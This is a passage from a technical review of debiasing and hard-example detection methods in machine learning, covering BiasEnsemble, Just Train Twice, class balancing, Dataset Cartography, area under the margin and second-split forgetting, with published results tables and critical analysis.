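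BiasEnsemble, the proposed fix, does the filtering without shortcut labels. It first trains five biased models from different random starting points for 1,000 steps each, using generalized cross-entropy. If at least three of the five give an example's label a probability below 0.99, BiasEnsemble treats the example as conflicting and drops it from the main biased model's training set. The debiased model still trains on all the examples. Five models work better than one because a shortcut such as gender consists of several visual cues, and one model may rely mainly on the lips while another relies on the hair.

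Lee and colleagues report the share of each kind of example that the filter keeps, from which we can work out what it removes. The table covers versions of four datasets in which about 1% of examples conflict with the shortcut. In BFFHQ, the task is to tell young faces from old ones, and the shortcut is gender. The shortcut is fur colour in Dogs & Cats and place in BAR, a set of action photographs.

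| Dataset | Conflicting images removed | Aligned images removed | Precision | Accuracy without → with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 484 of 491 | 22 of 54,509 | 96% | 76.8% → 81.2% |
| BFFHQ | 145 of 192 | 1,479 of 19,008 | 9% | 69.2% → 75.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 72 of 80 | 916 of 8,037 | 7% | 71.7% → 81.5% |
| BAR | 7 of 14 | 28 of 1,761 | 19% | 70.2% → 73.4% |

The filter is nearly perfect on the synthetic digits, but more than 90% of the images it removes from the face and pet photographs are aligned. Accuracy still improves, because losing 8% or 11% of the aligned images does the biased model little harm. The removed images would be much less suitable for upweighting.

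Lee and colleagues did not add wrong labels to these datasets. A red zero labeled 7 would fail the confidence test, as a green zero does, so the filter would keep it out of the biased model's training and that model's loss on it would stay high. Better bias amplification therefore probably makes the method more sensitive to label noise.

### Adding wrong labels

Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) ran a simple test of the effect of label noise in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*. They gave every digit the colour of its class, then replaced 1% of the labels with random ones, which made about 0.9% of them wrong. Colour also matched class in the test images, so a model could do well by using colour, shape or both. Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy, and Just Train Twice, which upweights training errors, reached 99.3%. Learning from Failure collapsed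 after a few iterations and never recovered. Its best accuracy, 63.9%, came at the start of training, before the weights had changed much.

This is close to a worst case, since the data contained no true conflicting examples and the biased model would keep failing only on the mislabeled examples. But the weight can't be the whole explanation, because a 2021 successor that uses the same formula and also swaps shortcut features between images reached 99.1% in the same test. Duboudin and colleagues give a single figure per method, so it is unclear how often the collapse would happen.

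Ahn and Yun's test did include conflicting examples. They made 1% of Colored MNIST conflicting and replaced 10% of the labels at random, so that 9% were wrong. Learning from Failure scored 29.9%, compared with 39.2% for standard training, and its 2021 successor did little better at 31.5%. This is unsurprising, because about 8.9% of the training set was aligned digits with wrong labels and about 0.9% was conflicting digits with correct ones. For every example that should have had a high weight, there were roughly ten that shouldn't. On BFFHQ with the same noise, Learning from Failure fell to 54.4%, compared with 71.4% for standard training and 50% for guessing.

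In 2022, Hwang and colleagues tried lower noise rates, replacing 0.5% to 5% of the labels in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class tends to have its own type of image distortion. Again, 1% of the examples conflicted. Their method, SelecMix, creates new conflicting examples by blending two images. It pairs images that have the same label but look different to a biased model, or that have different labels but look similar to it. The blend keeps the label of the image that is more likely to be conflicting. SelecMix stayed ahead of the other methods as noise increased, but the paper shows this only as curves, without the numbers.

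The researchers suggest that blending itself provides the robustness, since it is known to help against other disturbances. That seems more likely than better selection, because a red zero labeled 7 looks nothing like the green sevens that share its label. SelecMix would therefore tend to pick it as a partner and pass its wrong label on to the blend.

### What later methods kept

Later methods have tended to keep the biased helper model but change the weighting formula. Vandenhirtz and colleagues kept generalized cross-entropy but replaced the relative loss with (1 − p_B)^q, where p_B is the biased model's probability for the given label. In their architecture, this raised accuracy on Colored MNIST with 1% conflict from 74.2% to 80.0%. It also made the running averages unnecessary, but the new weight still depends on the given label. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical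 Perspective* (2024) describes other successors that took their weights from the biased model's gradients or from a committee of biased models.

Two studies of emotion recognition in speech also differ in how much of the method they keep. *EMO-Debias* (2025) adapted both generalized cross-entropy and the relative weight to recordings that can carry several emotions at once. *CO-VADA* (2025) kept a classifier trained with generalized cross-entropy and ranked the recordings by its loss, but altered voices to create new training data instead of reweighting the existing recordings. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that the results of methods that use such a helper classifier depend heavily on how strongly it captures the shortcut, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' findings.

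*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also omits the special loss. It trains an ordinary model on CelebA for one epoch, treats the model's predictions as shortcut labels, and uses those labels to find a less biased subnetwork inside a trained network. The results were competitive with Learning from Failure.

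## The misclassified examples in Just Train Twice

In 2021, Liu and colleagues introduced Just Train Twice, which does not need Learning from Failure's special loss function or its two networks that train side by side. The method trains an ordinary network for a limited time, lists the examples it misclassifies, and then trains a second network on data in which each of those examples appears many times. Liu and colleagues also published how often each group appears among the misclassified examples, so readers can work out what the second network learns from.

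### The algorithm and its settings

Just Train Twice has four steps:

1. Train the identification model on the full training set with standard training, and stop after T epochs.
2. Collect its error set E.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of every example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on the new set with standard training.

Copying an example has the same effect as multiplying its loss, so the final model minimises

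λ · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over E, + Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over all other examples

With λ = 1 this is standard training. Without the limit T, the error set could end up empty.

The training examples need no group labels, but a smaller validation set does. Liu and colleagues tried several values for T, λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. They kept the combination whose final model had the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set:

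| Dataset | T (epochs) | λ | Learning rate | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The model was still undertrained after 60 epochs on Waterbirds because its learning rate was a hundredth of the one chosen for standard training and its weight penalty was 10,000 times as strong.

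### Results against CVaR DRO and group DRO

The closest existing method was CVaR DRO, which also emphasises high-loss examples without group labels. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. The method minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction α of the training set:

CVaR loss = max over weights q of Σ qᵢ · ℓᵢ, where the qᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(α · n)

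CVaR averages the loss over the worst fraction α of the examples because it caps the weight each example can have. With α = 0.2 and the 4,795 Waterbirds images, no image can have more than 1/959 of the total weight, so the weighted loss is highest when the weight is spread evenly over the 959 images with the highest loss. At α = 1 every example has the same weight, as in standard training. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR loss, so lowering the CVaR loss protects every group at least that large without group labels. Tuning selected α = 0.2 on Waterbirds, which is far too large for this guarantee to cover the waterbirds on land, since they make up 1.2% of the training set.

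The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. All methods used the validation group labels for tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
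| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Averaged over the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Group DRO is a weak reference on CivilComments because it can't handle overlapping groups, so it had to use the four coarse ones.

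### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues checked the error sets against the training group labels, which the method does not use. They reported precision and recall for the group on which standard training does worst. The last column is recall × group share ÷ precision, from the identity given earlier.

| Dataset | Worst group | Precision | Recall | Group's share of the data | Error set's share of the data |
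|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 19.1% | 87.5% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 9.4% | 94.7% | 0.9% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 2.2% | 67.1% | 1.0% | 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 7.8% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 11% |

Recall is high for every error set, but between 81% and 98% of each set lies outside the worst group. For Waterbirds, the published figures are enough to reconstruct the makeup of the error set. A recall of 87.5% means that the set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and a precision of 19.1% implies that it has 257 images in total. Each group's share of the error set is its share of the data multiplied by its enrichment, which is 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. The last column shows each group's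 share of the final model's training data, before and after the flagged images are copied 100 times.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group flagged | Share of the error set | Share of training, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 19% | 1% → 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37% | 26% | 4% → 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% | 22% → 48% |
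| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 73% → 13% |

Only 117 of the 257 images (45.5%) conflict with the shortcut. More than half are waterbirds on water, which a model relying only on the background would classify correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to class imbalance, which makes a weakly trained model favour "landbird". This would also explain why the model misclassifies most waterbirds on land but correctly classifies nearly two-thirds of the landbirds on water.

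A theorem from Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, shows how much the imbalance matters. They assume that the first model's prediction matches the shortcut on all but a fraction ε of examples, whatever the group. If the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction ρ of the data, then

share of the error set that conflicts with the shortcut = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

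With the values used for Waterbirds, ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%. It spreads the errors on aligned images evenly over both classes, but in the actual error set, the aligned waterbirds have an error rate more than 100 times that of the aligned landbirds.

The CelebA error set is even more one-sided. Blond women, for whom the gender shortcut holds, make up about 76% of it and blond men about 9%, although only 15% of people in the training data are blond. Almost all the remaining errors come from one non-blond group. The paper lists that group as non-blond men, but standard training does worse on non-blond women (95.1% test accuracy, against 99.3% for non-blond men), so the paper may have swapped the rows for these two groups.

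On CivilComments, the error set is almost identical to the toxic class. It covers about 11% of the data, and toxic comments make up 11.3%. All eight groups of toxic comments that mention an identity have an enrichment of about 8.5, so around 96% of their comments are in the error set. The corresponding non-toxic groups have an enrichment of at most 0.09, so at most about 1% of theirs are. The identification model must have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic. The optimiser probably contributed, since tuning selected plain gradient descent for the identification model, and BERT learns slowly at such a small learning rate.

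The MultiNLI error set is large, and about 96% of its pairs contain no negation word. Copying the whole set six times raises the worst group only from 1.0% to about 1.7% of the training data. It still weakens the shortcut from negation words to the contradiction label, because the model rarely misclassifies contradictions that contain a negation word, so few of these are copied. Their share of all pairs with a negation word falls from 76% to about 53%. Worst-group accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, the smallest gain among the four datasets.

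These figures don't distinguish rare examples from mislabeled ones, because the groups are defined by the given labels. A meadowlark in a forest that is mislabeled as a waterbird counts as a waterbird on land, so flagging it raises the measured precision. The final model then trains on the wrong label 100 times per epoch. This makes the method vulnerable to label noise, which led later researchers to remove outliers from the error set.

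### Removing and swapping examples

Liu and colleagues changed the Waterbirds error set in two ways to find out which parts matter. When they removed all the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every flagged image with another from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. They concluded that the group proportions of the error set matter, not the particular images.

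The proportions show why the aligned waterbirds help. Before upweighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. Afterward, 75% and 64% are, so the background is a poor clue to the class. If the waterbirds on water are removed from the upweighted set and λ stays at 100, only 18% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 64% of landbirds. A model can then learn to treat water as a sign of a landbird. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to class imbalance, but this reversal could also explain it. Retuning λ after the removal could test the two explanations.

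A further experiment used the true group labels to upweight only the shortcut-conflicting examples, and all of them. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%, compared with 86.7% when upweighting the error set. With a single factor for both conflicting groups, λ = 19 would make the background uninformative in each class, but waterbirds would still be only 23% of the reweighted data, and any larger factor would start to reverse the shortcut. On CelebA, the same experiment gave 57.2%, compared with 81.1% for the error set. The conflicting examples in CelebA include non-blond women, the largest group in the dataset, so upweighting them makes blond hair even rarer. A flagged set that contains only conflicting examples can therefore be worse to train on than one with many false positives, at least when every flagged example gets the same weight.

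The swap test is weaker evidence than it looks. The error set already contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so any replacement from that group was probably already in the set. The test is more informative about the other groups, where most images were unflagged. It also doesn't rule out the mislabeled meadowlarks as a factor, since an image can be swapped for one with the same wrong label. In a related test, Liu and colleagues replaced the aligned images in the error set with random aligned ones, ignoring class, and worst-group accuracy fell clearly. About three-quarters of all aligned images are landbirds on land, so this replacement would remove roughly 100 of the 136 waterbirds on water.

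### Class balancing as a rival explanation

If error sets consist largely of the rarer class, a simpler method might do as well. Idrissi and colleagues tested this in 2021 by drawing training examples so that each batch contains, on average, the same number from every class. This class reweighting requires no identification model or group labels for training. They also tried class subsampling, which discards examples until the classes are the same size. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and the table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs of the best combination.

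| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting (needs group labels) | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |

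The differences between standard training, Just Train Twice and class reweighting were not statistically significant on any dataset. Class reweighting has two fewer settings to tune than Just Train Twice and took about half as long per epoch. Subsampling did badly, possibly because it can throw away most of a small group by chance.

The case for the rival explanation is strongest on CivilComments, where Just Train Twice and class reweighting score almost the same, as expected if the error set is the toxic class. With λ = 6, toxic comments make up about 42% of the final training data, close to an even split. Liu and colleagues themselves note that balancing the labels matches group DRO on this dataset.

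The comparison is less conclusive on the other datasets. Standard training already did so well on Waterbirds that there was little gain to attribute to either method. On CelebA, the results of Just Train Twice varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Also, 50 random combinations cover its six settings more thinly than the four settings of standard training. Class balancing cannot account for the gain that Liu and colleagues found on MultiNLI, because the three classes are equally common, but Idrissi and colleagues did not reproduce that gain.

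Class balancing also leaves the correlation between the shortcut and the label in place, whereas upweighting the Waterbirds error set nearly cancels it. Balancing the groups should therefore improve on class balancing alone, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that explicit group balancing consistently improved worst-group accuracy over class balancing.

Upweighting can eventually lower worst-group accuracy, however the weights are chosen. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that with class-balanced upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy first improves and then collapses during long training, probably because the model overfits to the few minority examples in the rare class, which it sees repeatedly. Just Train Twice probably runs the same risk, since on CelebA it repeats each of about 1,300 images of blond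 men 50 times per epoch. Stopping at the right time prevents the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some measure of worst-group accuracy.

### Tuning with and without group labels

Just Train Twice needs group labels on the validation set to choose its settings well. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Standard training tuned with group labels did better on both datasets. With the same change, CVaR DRO fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, and Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%.

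Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy tends to lead to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights. Both let the identification model memorise the minority examples, which removes them from the error set, and let the final model memorise its upsampled copies instead of learning the core feature. Liu and colleagues varied T alone on Waterbirds, from 20 to 100 epochs, and worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60. It fell with shorter training, because the identification model made many errors unrelated to the shortcut, and with longer training, because it made too few errors of any kind.

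Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence. Selecting by average accuracy lowered the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice by 19.7 points on average, to 54.4%. Standard training lost 15.6 points and class reweighting 13.1, so both ended up ahead of Just Train Twice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on data where the shortcut disappears at test time. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On chest X-rays with pacemakers as the shortcut, Just Train Twice without validation group labels scored 0.734, compared with 0.740 for standard training. Defining groups by class and pacemaker raised its score to 0.791, but adding the patient's sex lowered it to 0.682, perhaps because the smallest groups became too small to measure reliably. The method worked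 well without any group labels only on coloured digits, where it scored 0.925, compared with 0.792 for standard training.

The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the original set (119 images) gave 86.9%, though a twentieth gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough. But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful, because half of the birds in each class are on the wrong background. A validation set taken from a biased training set has the same bias as the training set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested other correction methods under those conditions and found that having so few minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable.

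A 2023 successor, *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023), replaces validation group labels with a simple rule, which is to choose the model whose accuracy differs least between classes. With C classes, the quantity to minimise is

ClassDiff = the average of |accuracy on class i − accuracy on class j| over all C(C − 1)/2 pairs of classes

The successor lost little or no worst-group accuracy this way on the datasets tested. The rule works when the shortcut harms one class more than another, as it does for blond hair in CelebA. If the shortcut harmed all classes equally, their accuracies would be equal even for a model that relied on it completely, and the rule could not detect that reliance.

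### Why frequent updates hurt

Just Train Twice and CVaR DRO both emphasise badly fitted examples, but their results differ greatly. One difference is that Just Train Twice chooses its examples once, while CVaR DRO chooses them again at every step. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues trained the identification model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, then replaced the error set with the final model's errors every K epochs. They retuned the other settings for each K.

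| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Updating the error set hurt performance only when the updates were close together. Updating every 30 epochs did as well as never updating (86.7%), and updating every 50 did slightly better. These results support a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that holding the error set fixed appears critical.

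A plausible reason is that the final model soon fits the examples weighted 100 times. At the next update, those examples leave the error set and lose their extra weight, the model drifts back towards the shortcut, and they become errors again. Longer intervals between updates give the model time to learn from each set. CVaR DRO was unstable in a similar way on Waterbirds. The share of waterbirds on land that it upweighted fluctuated during training and fell as low as 20%, while Just Train Twice upweighted 87.5% of them throughout.

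The main problem on CelebA was that the upweighted set was too small. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.00852, which makes the set exactly as large as the group of blond men, but it contained only 13% of them. The Just Train Twice error set is about ten times as large and contained 94.7% of them, with slightly lower precision. Finding most of a small group with such a noisy signal requires flagging far more examples than the group contains.

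### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Just Train Twice is now mainly a baseline that newer methods beat. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with six later methods that also have group labels only for the validation set. Just Train Twice has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the seven on Waterbirds (83.8%, against 86.3% to 90.9% for the others) and on CelebA (81.5%, against 82.0% to 90.4%). On CivilComments, it reaches 69.3% and beats two of the six.

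The methods are not quite comparable because Just Train Twice uses the validation group labels only to choose its settings, while some of the newer methods also train with them. For example, Jo and colleagues' method gives a training image more weight if it resembles validation images from the minority groups.

Many recent papers also copy the 2021 results into their tables instead of rerunning the method. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) reran it in *SpurCon* and got 84.5% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points over five runs. This is close to the original 86.7%, which suggests that the Waterbirds result is reproducible even though its cause is disputed.

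Just Train Twice has weaker results on less familiar data. *SpurCon* reports that it reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on chest X-rays where medical devices are the shortcut. A linear classifier on features from a pretrained medical image model, with weights that balanced the estimated groups, reached 71.0%. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, *SAGE* (2026) lists 64.6% for Just Train Twice and 72.8% for deep feature reweighting, which refits only a network's last layer on group-balanced data.

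Just Train Twice has had mixed results on skin-lesion images. Garg and colleagues adapted the method to a dataset in which coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Its AUC was 0.892, below the 0.957 that earlier work reports for standard training, and it was also lower on the images without patches (0.862 against 0.922). On a different dataset, where rulers are the shortcut, Nadir and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 51.0% for Just Train Twice and 26.9% for deep feature reweighting.

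## Telling mislabeled, rare and complex examples apart

Liu and colleagues could count the waterbirds on land in their error set, but they could not tell how many of these were landbirds with a wrong label. To test whether a signal distinguishes rare examples from mislabeled ones, researchers need to know why each example is difficult. They usually create the difficulty themselves, for instance by changing some labels at random or deleting most of the images of one kind.

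Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, sort hard examples into three kinds: mislabeled examples; outliers, which come from outside the data the model should handle; and atypical examples, which are valid but rare. The distinction matters because someone cleaning a dataset may want to delete outliers but collect more atypical examples. Seedat and colleagues also reviewed how difficulty scores had been tested, and found that the papers introducing forgetting counts, Dataset Cartography, the area under the margin and second-split forgetting had no quantitative test on atypical examples.

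A waterbird in a forest would count as atypical, but unlike most rare examples, it shares a conspicuous feature with the opposite class.

### Confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, describe each training example by two numbers. If p(e) is the probability that the model assigns to the given label at the end of epoch e, and training lasts E epochs, then

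confidence μ = (1/E) · Σ p(e)

variability σ = √[ (1/E) · Σ (p(e) − μ)² ]

They computed both for RoBERTa-large on four text datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and WinoGrande. Each WinoGrande sentence has a blank that the model must fill with one of two options. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, which the researchers call easy-to-learn. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, meaning the model gives the labeled answer a low probability throughout training. They call examples with high variability ambiguous because this probability fluctuates during training, though people may find the examples clear.

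A shortcut-conflicting example could be either hard-to-learn or ambiguous. If the model relies on the shortcut throughout training, the example is hard-to-learn. If p(e) jumps from near 0 to near 1 halfway through training, the example is ambiguous, because μ is about 0.5 and σ is also about 0.5, its highest possible value.

To see how mislabeled examples behave in training, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande and trained again. The model's confidence on the flipped examples fell sharply. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated them from the rest with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 100%, compared with 70% for one that used only variability. However, the researchers had flipped only examples that the model originally found easy, which made this an easy test.

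The researchers then ran the confidence classifier on the original labels, and two of them relabeled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing those labels.

| Dataset | Flagged | Mislabeled or ambiguous among flagged | Mislabeled or ambiguous among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |
| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 | 67% | 13% |

The flags are fairly precise, but they miss most of the problem examples. On SNLI, 76% of the flagged pairs is about 11,400, and 4% of the others is about 19,400, so recall is only about 37%. On WinoGrande it is below 1%. These are rough estimates, since the 4% corresponds to two pairs out of 50. (The paper gives the same sample size for WinoGrande, which can't be right for the flagged examples, as there were only 31.)

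The percentages also combine wrong labels with examples that the two annotators found too ambiguous to label. Confidence doesn't separate these two kinds of example well. On SNLI examples with several human annotations, low confidence often went with annotator disagreement, and variability added little information once confidence was known.

Despite the errors among them, hard examples were useful for training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of each dataset and tested them on data from other sources:

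| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 86.0% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 87.2% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| High-variability third | 87.6% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

This fits with the relabeling results because the subsets were large. A third of SNLI is about 167,000 pairs, so even if all 15,000 flagged pairs were in the hard-to-learn third, they would make up only 9% of it. Smaller subsets failed, and a model trained on only the 17% of WinoGrande with the highest variability did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples fixed this. The failure resembles the poor results that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got from forgettable examples alone.

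The gains on outside data suggest that the hard thirds contain examples that reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. But the datasets had no group labels, so it is unclear whether minority examples caused the gains.

### A threshold from deliberately wrong labels

A random flip can accidentally correct a label that was wrong to begin with, which makes flipped labels an imperfect guide to what a mislabeled example looks like. In 2020, Pleiss and colleagues avoided this by inventing a class that doesn't exist. Their procedure finds a cut-off for the area under the margin (AUM), the average margin over training:

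1. From N images in c classes, choose N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to an extra class.
2. Train the network, record every image's AUM, and stop before the first drop in the learning rate, while the network has memorised little.
3. Find the AUM below which 99% of the extra-class images fall.
4. Flag all other images at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different random choice, to score the images that were in the extra class.

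The images in the extra class have nothing in common, so the network can fit them only by memorising them one at a time. It has to learn an ordinary mislabeled image in much the same way. If a bird image is labeled "dog", its own updates push the network towards "dog", but updates from other bird images push it towards "bird", so the mislabeled image's margin stays low for most of training.

With uniformly random wrong labels and high noise rates, precision and recall were both at least 90%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, deleting the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained on only the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, deleting the flagged images gave a slightly lower test error (34.5%) than training on only the unchanged labels (35.5%). The method must have removed some images whose labels nobody had changed, and average error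 can't show whether those images were mislabeled in the original data or belonged to a small group.

Systematic errors are much harder to detect. When Pleiss and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the next class, deleting the flagged images reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. If 40% of birds are labeled "dog", the network learns to give a typical bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". The wrong label has far more support than the extra class gets, so the threshold is too low to catch the mislabeled birds. The meadowlarks in Waterbirds are a milder case of the same problem.

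Pleiss and colleagues warned that identification errors could amplify existing biases in a dataset, but they didn't test data with a known shortcut. The procedure would also be awkward on Waterbirds because, with only two classes, each run would put a third of the images into the extra class, including about 19 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

### Learning on one half, forgetting on the other

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, looked for a signal that treats mislabeled and rare examples differently. They split the training set at random into halves A and B, then proceeded in two stages:

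1. Train a network on A until it classifies all of A correctly. An example's learning time is the first epoch after which the network always gets it right.
2. Continue training the same network on B alone, while still checking its predictions on A. An example's forgetting time is the first epoch after which the network never gets it right.

This differs from Toneva and colleagues' forgetting events, which happen while the example is still in the training set. In the second stage the network no longer trains on A, so whether it forgets an example from A depends on whether B contains similar examples and how they are labeled.

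Maini and colleagues analyse this in a linear model with two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Training on B changes the weights w by a sum over B's examples, each with a coefficient βⱼ that is never negative:

change in w = Σ βⱼ · yⱼ · xⱼ

The network's score in favour of the given label y of an example x from A is y · (w · x). It therefore changes by

Σ βⱼ · (y · yⱼ) · (x · xⱼ)

The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are. The middle factor is +1 if their labels agree and −1 if they don't. The three kinds of hard example differ in which terms dominate:

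| Example in A | Similar examples in B | Learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | Many, with the opposite label | Late | Quickly |
| Rare | None | Late | Slowly |
| Complex | Many, with the same label | Late | Hardly at all |

Mislabeled, rare and complex examples are all learned late, so early errors and high loss do not separate them. Complex examples are intrinsically hard because they come from a group whose distinguishing features are weak compared with the noise. The terms affecting a rare example's prediction are small and random, so the prediction drifts and, after unlimited training, is no better than a coin toss. By the theorem, there is with high probability a point in the second stage when the prediction for the mislabeled example has flipped and the one for the rare example has not.

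### Tests on images and text

On real data, Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the images in each half a random wrong label and measured how well various signals ranked the mislabeled images above the correctly labeled ones. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting time on B | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning time on A | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 |
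| Summed probability of the given label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Forgetting and learning times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

The paper's introduction compares forgetting time, which scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10, with signals from ordinary training, which scored between 0.58 and 0.90. That range omits the summed probability, which is essentially Dataset Cartography's confidence measure and did slightly better than forgetting time. Forgetting time alone therefore has no clear advantage for simply detecting wrong labels, though combining it with learning time helps.

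The value of 0.300 for forgetting events means that the network forgot mislabeled CIFAR-100 images less often than correctly labeled ones, the opposite of what Toneva and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learns a mislabeled image very late, which leaves little time to forget it.

The advantage of forgetting time is clearer when some correctly labeled examples are also hard. Maini and colleagues combined four MNIST digits with four CIFAR-10 classes and paired each digit with one kind of photograph under the same label. For example, the digit zero and airplanes were both labeled 0. They also mislabeled 10% of the images. Photographs are much more complex than digits, and the network learned many correctly labeled photographs as late as mislabeled ones. In the second stage, it quickly forgot the mislabeled images but still got most of the correctly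 labeled photographs right.

The evidence on rare examples is weaker. The researchers turned CIFAR-100 into a task with 20 broad classes, such as trees, each containing five subclasses, such as maple and palm. They left the subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images and averaged the results over 20 random versions. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the subclass, but forgetting time hardly did. This helps distinguish rare examples from mislabeled ones, but it doesn't show that rare images are forgotten slowly, a result that comes from the theory and from simulated data.

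The results may differ because even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half, whereas in the theory a rare example has no counterpart in B. The 56 waterbirds on land would be more like the CIFAR-100 subclasses, with about 28 in each half.

Maini and colleagues also removed images and retrained the network. When no labels had been changed, removing the images learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so many of them must have been useful. Removing the images forgotten first lowered accuracy less than random removal, and when 10% of the labels were wrong, it improved accuracy. For SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the paper lists ten that BERT forgot within three epochs, and all have wrong labels, such as a positive label for "Lacks depth".

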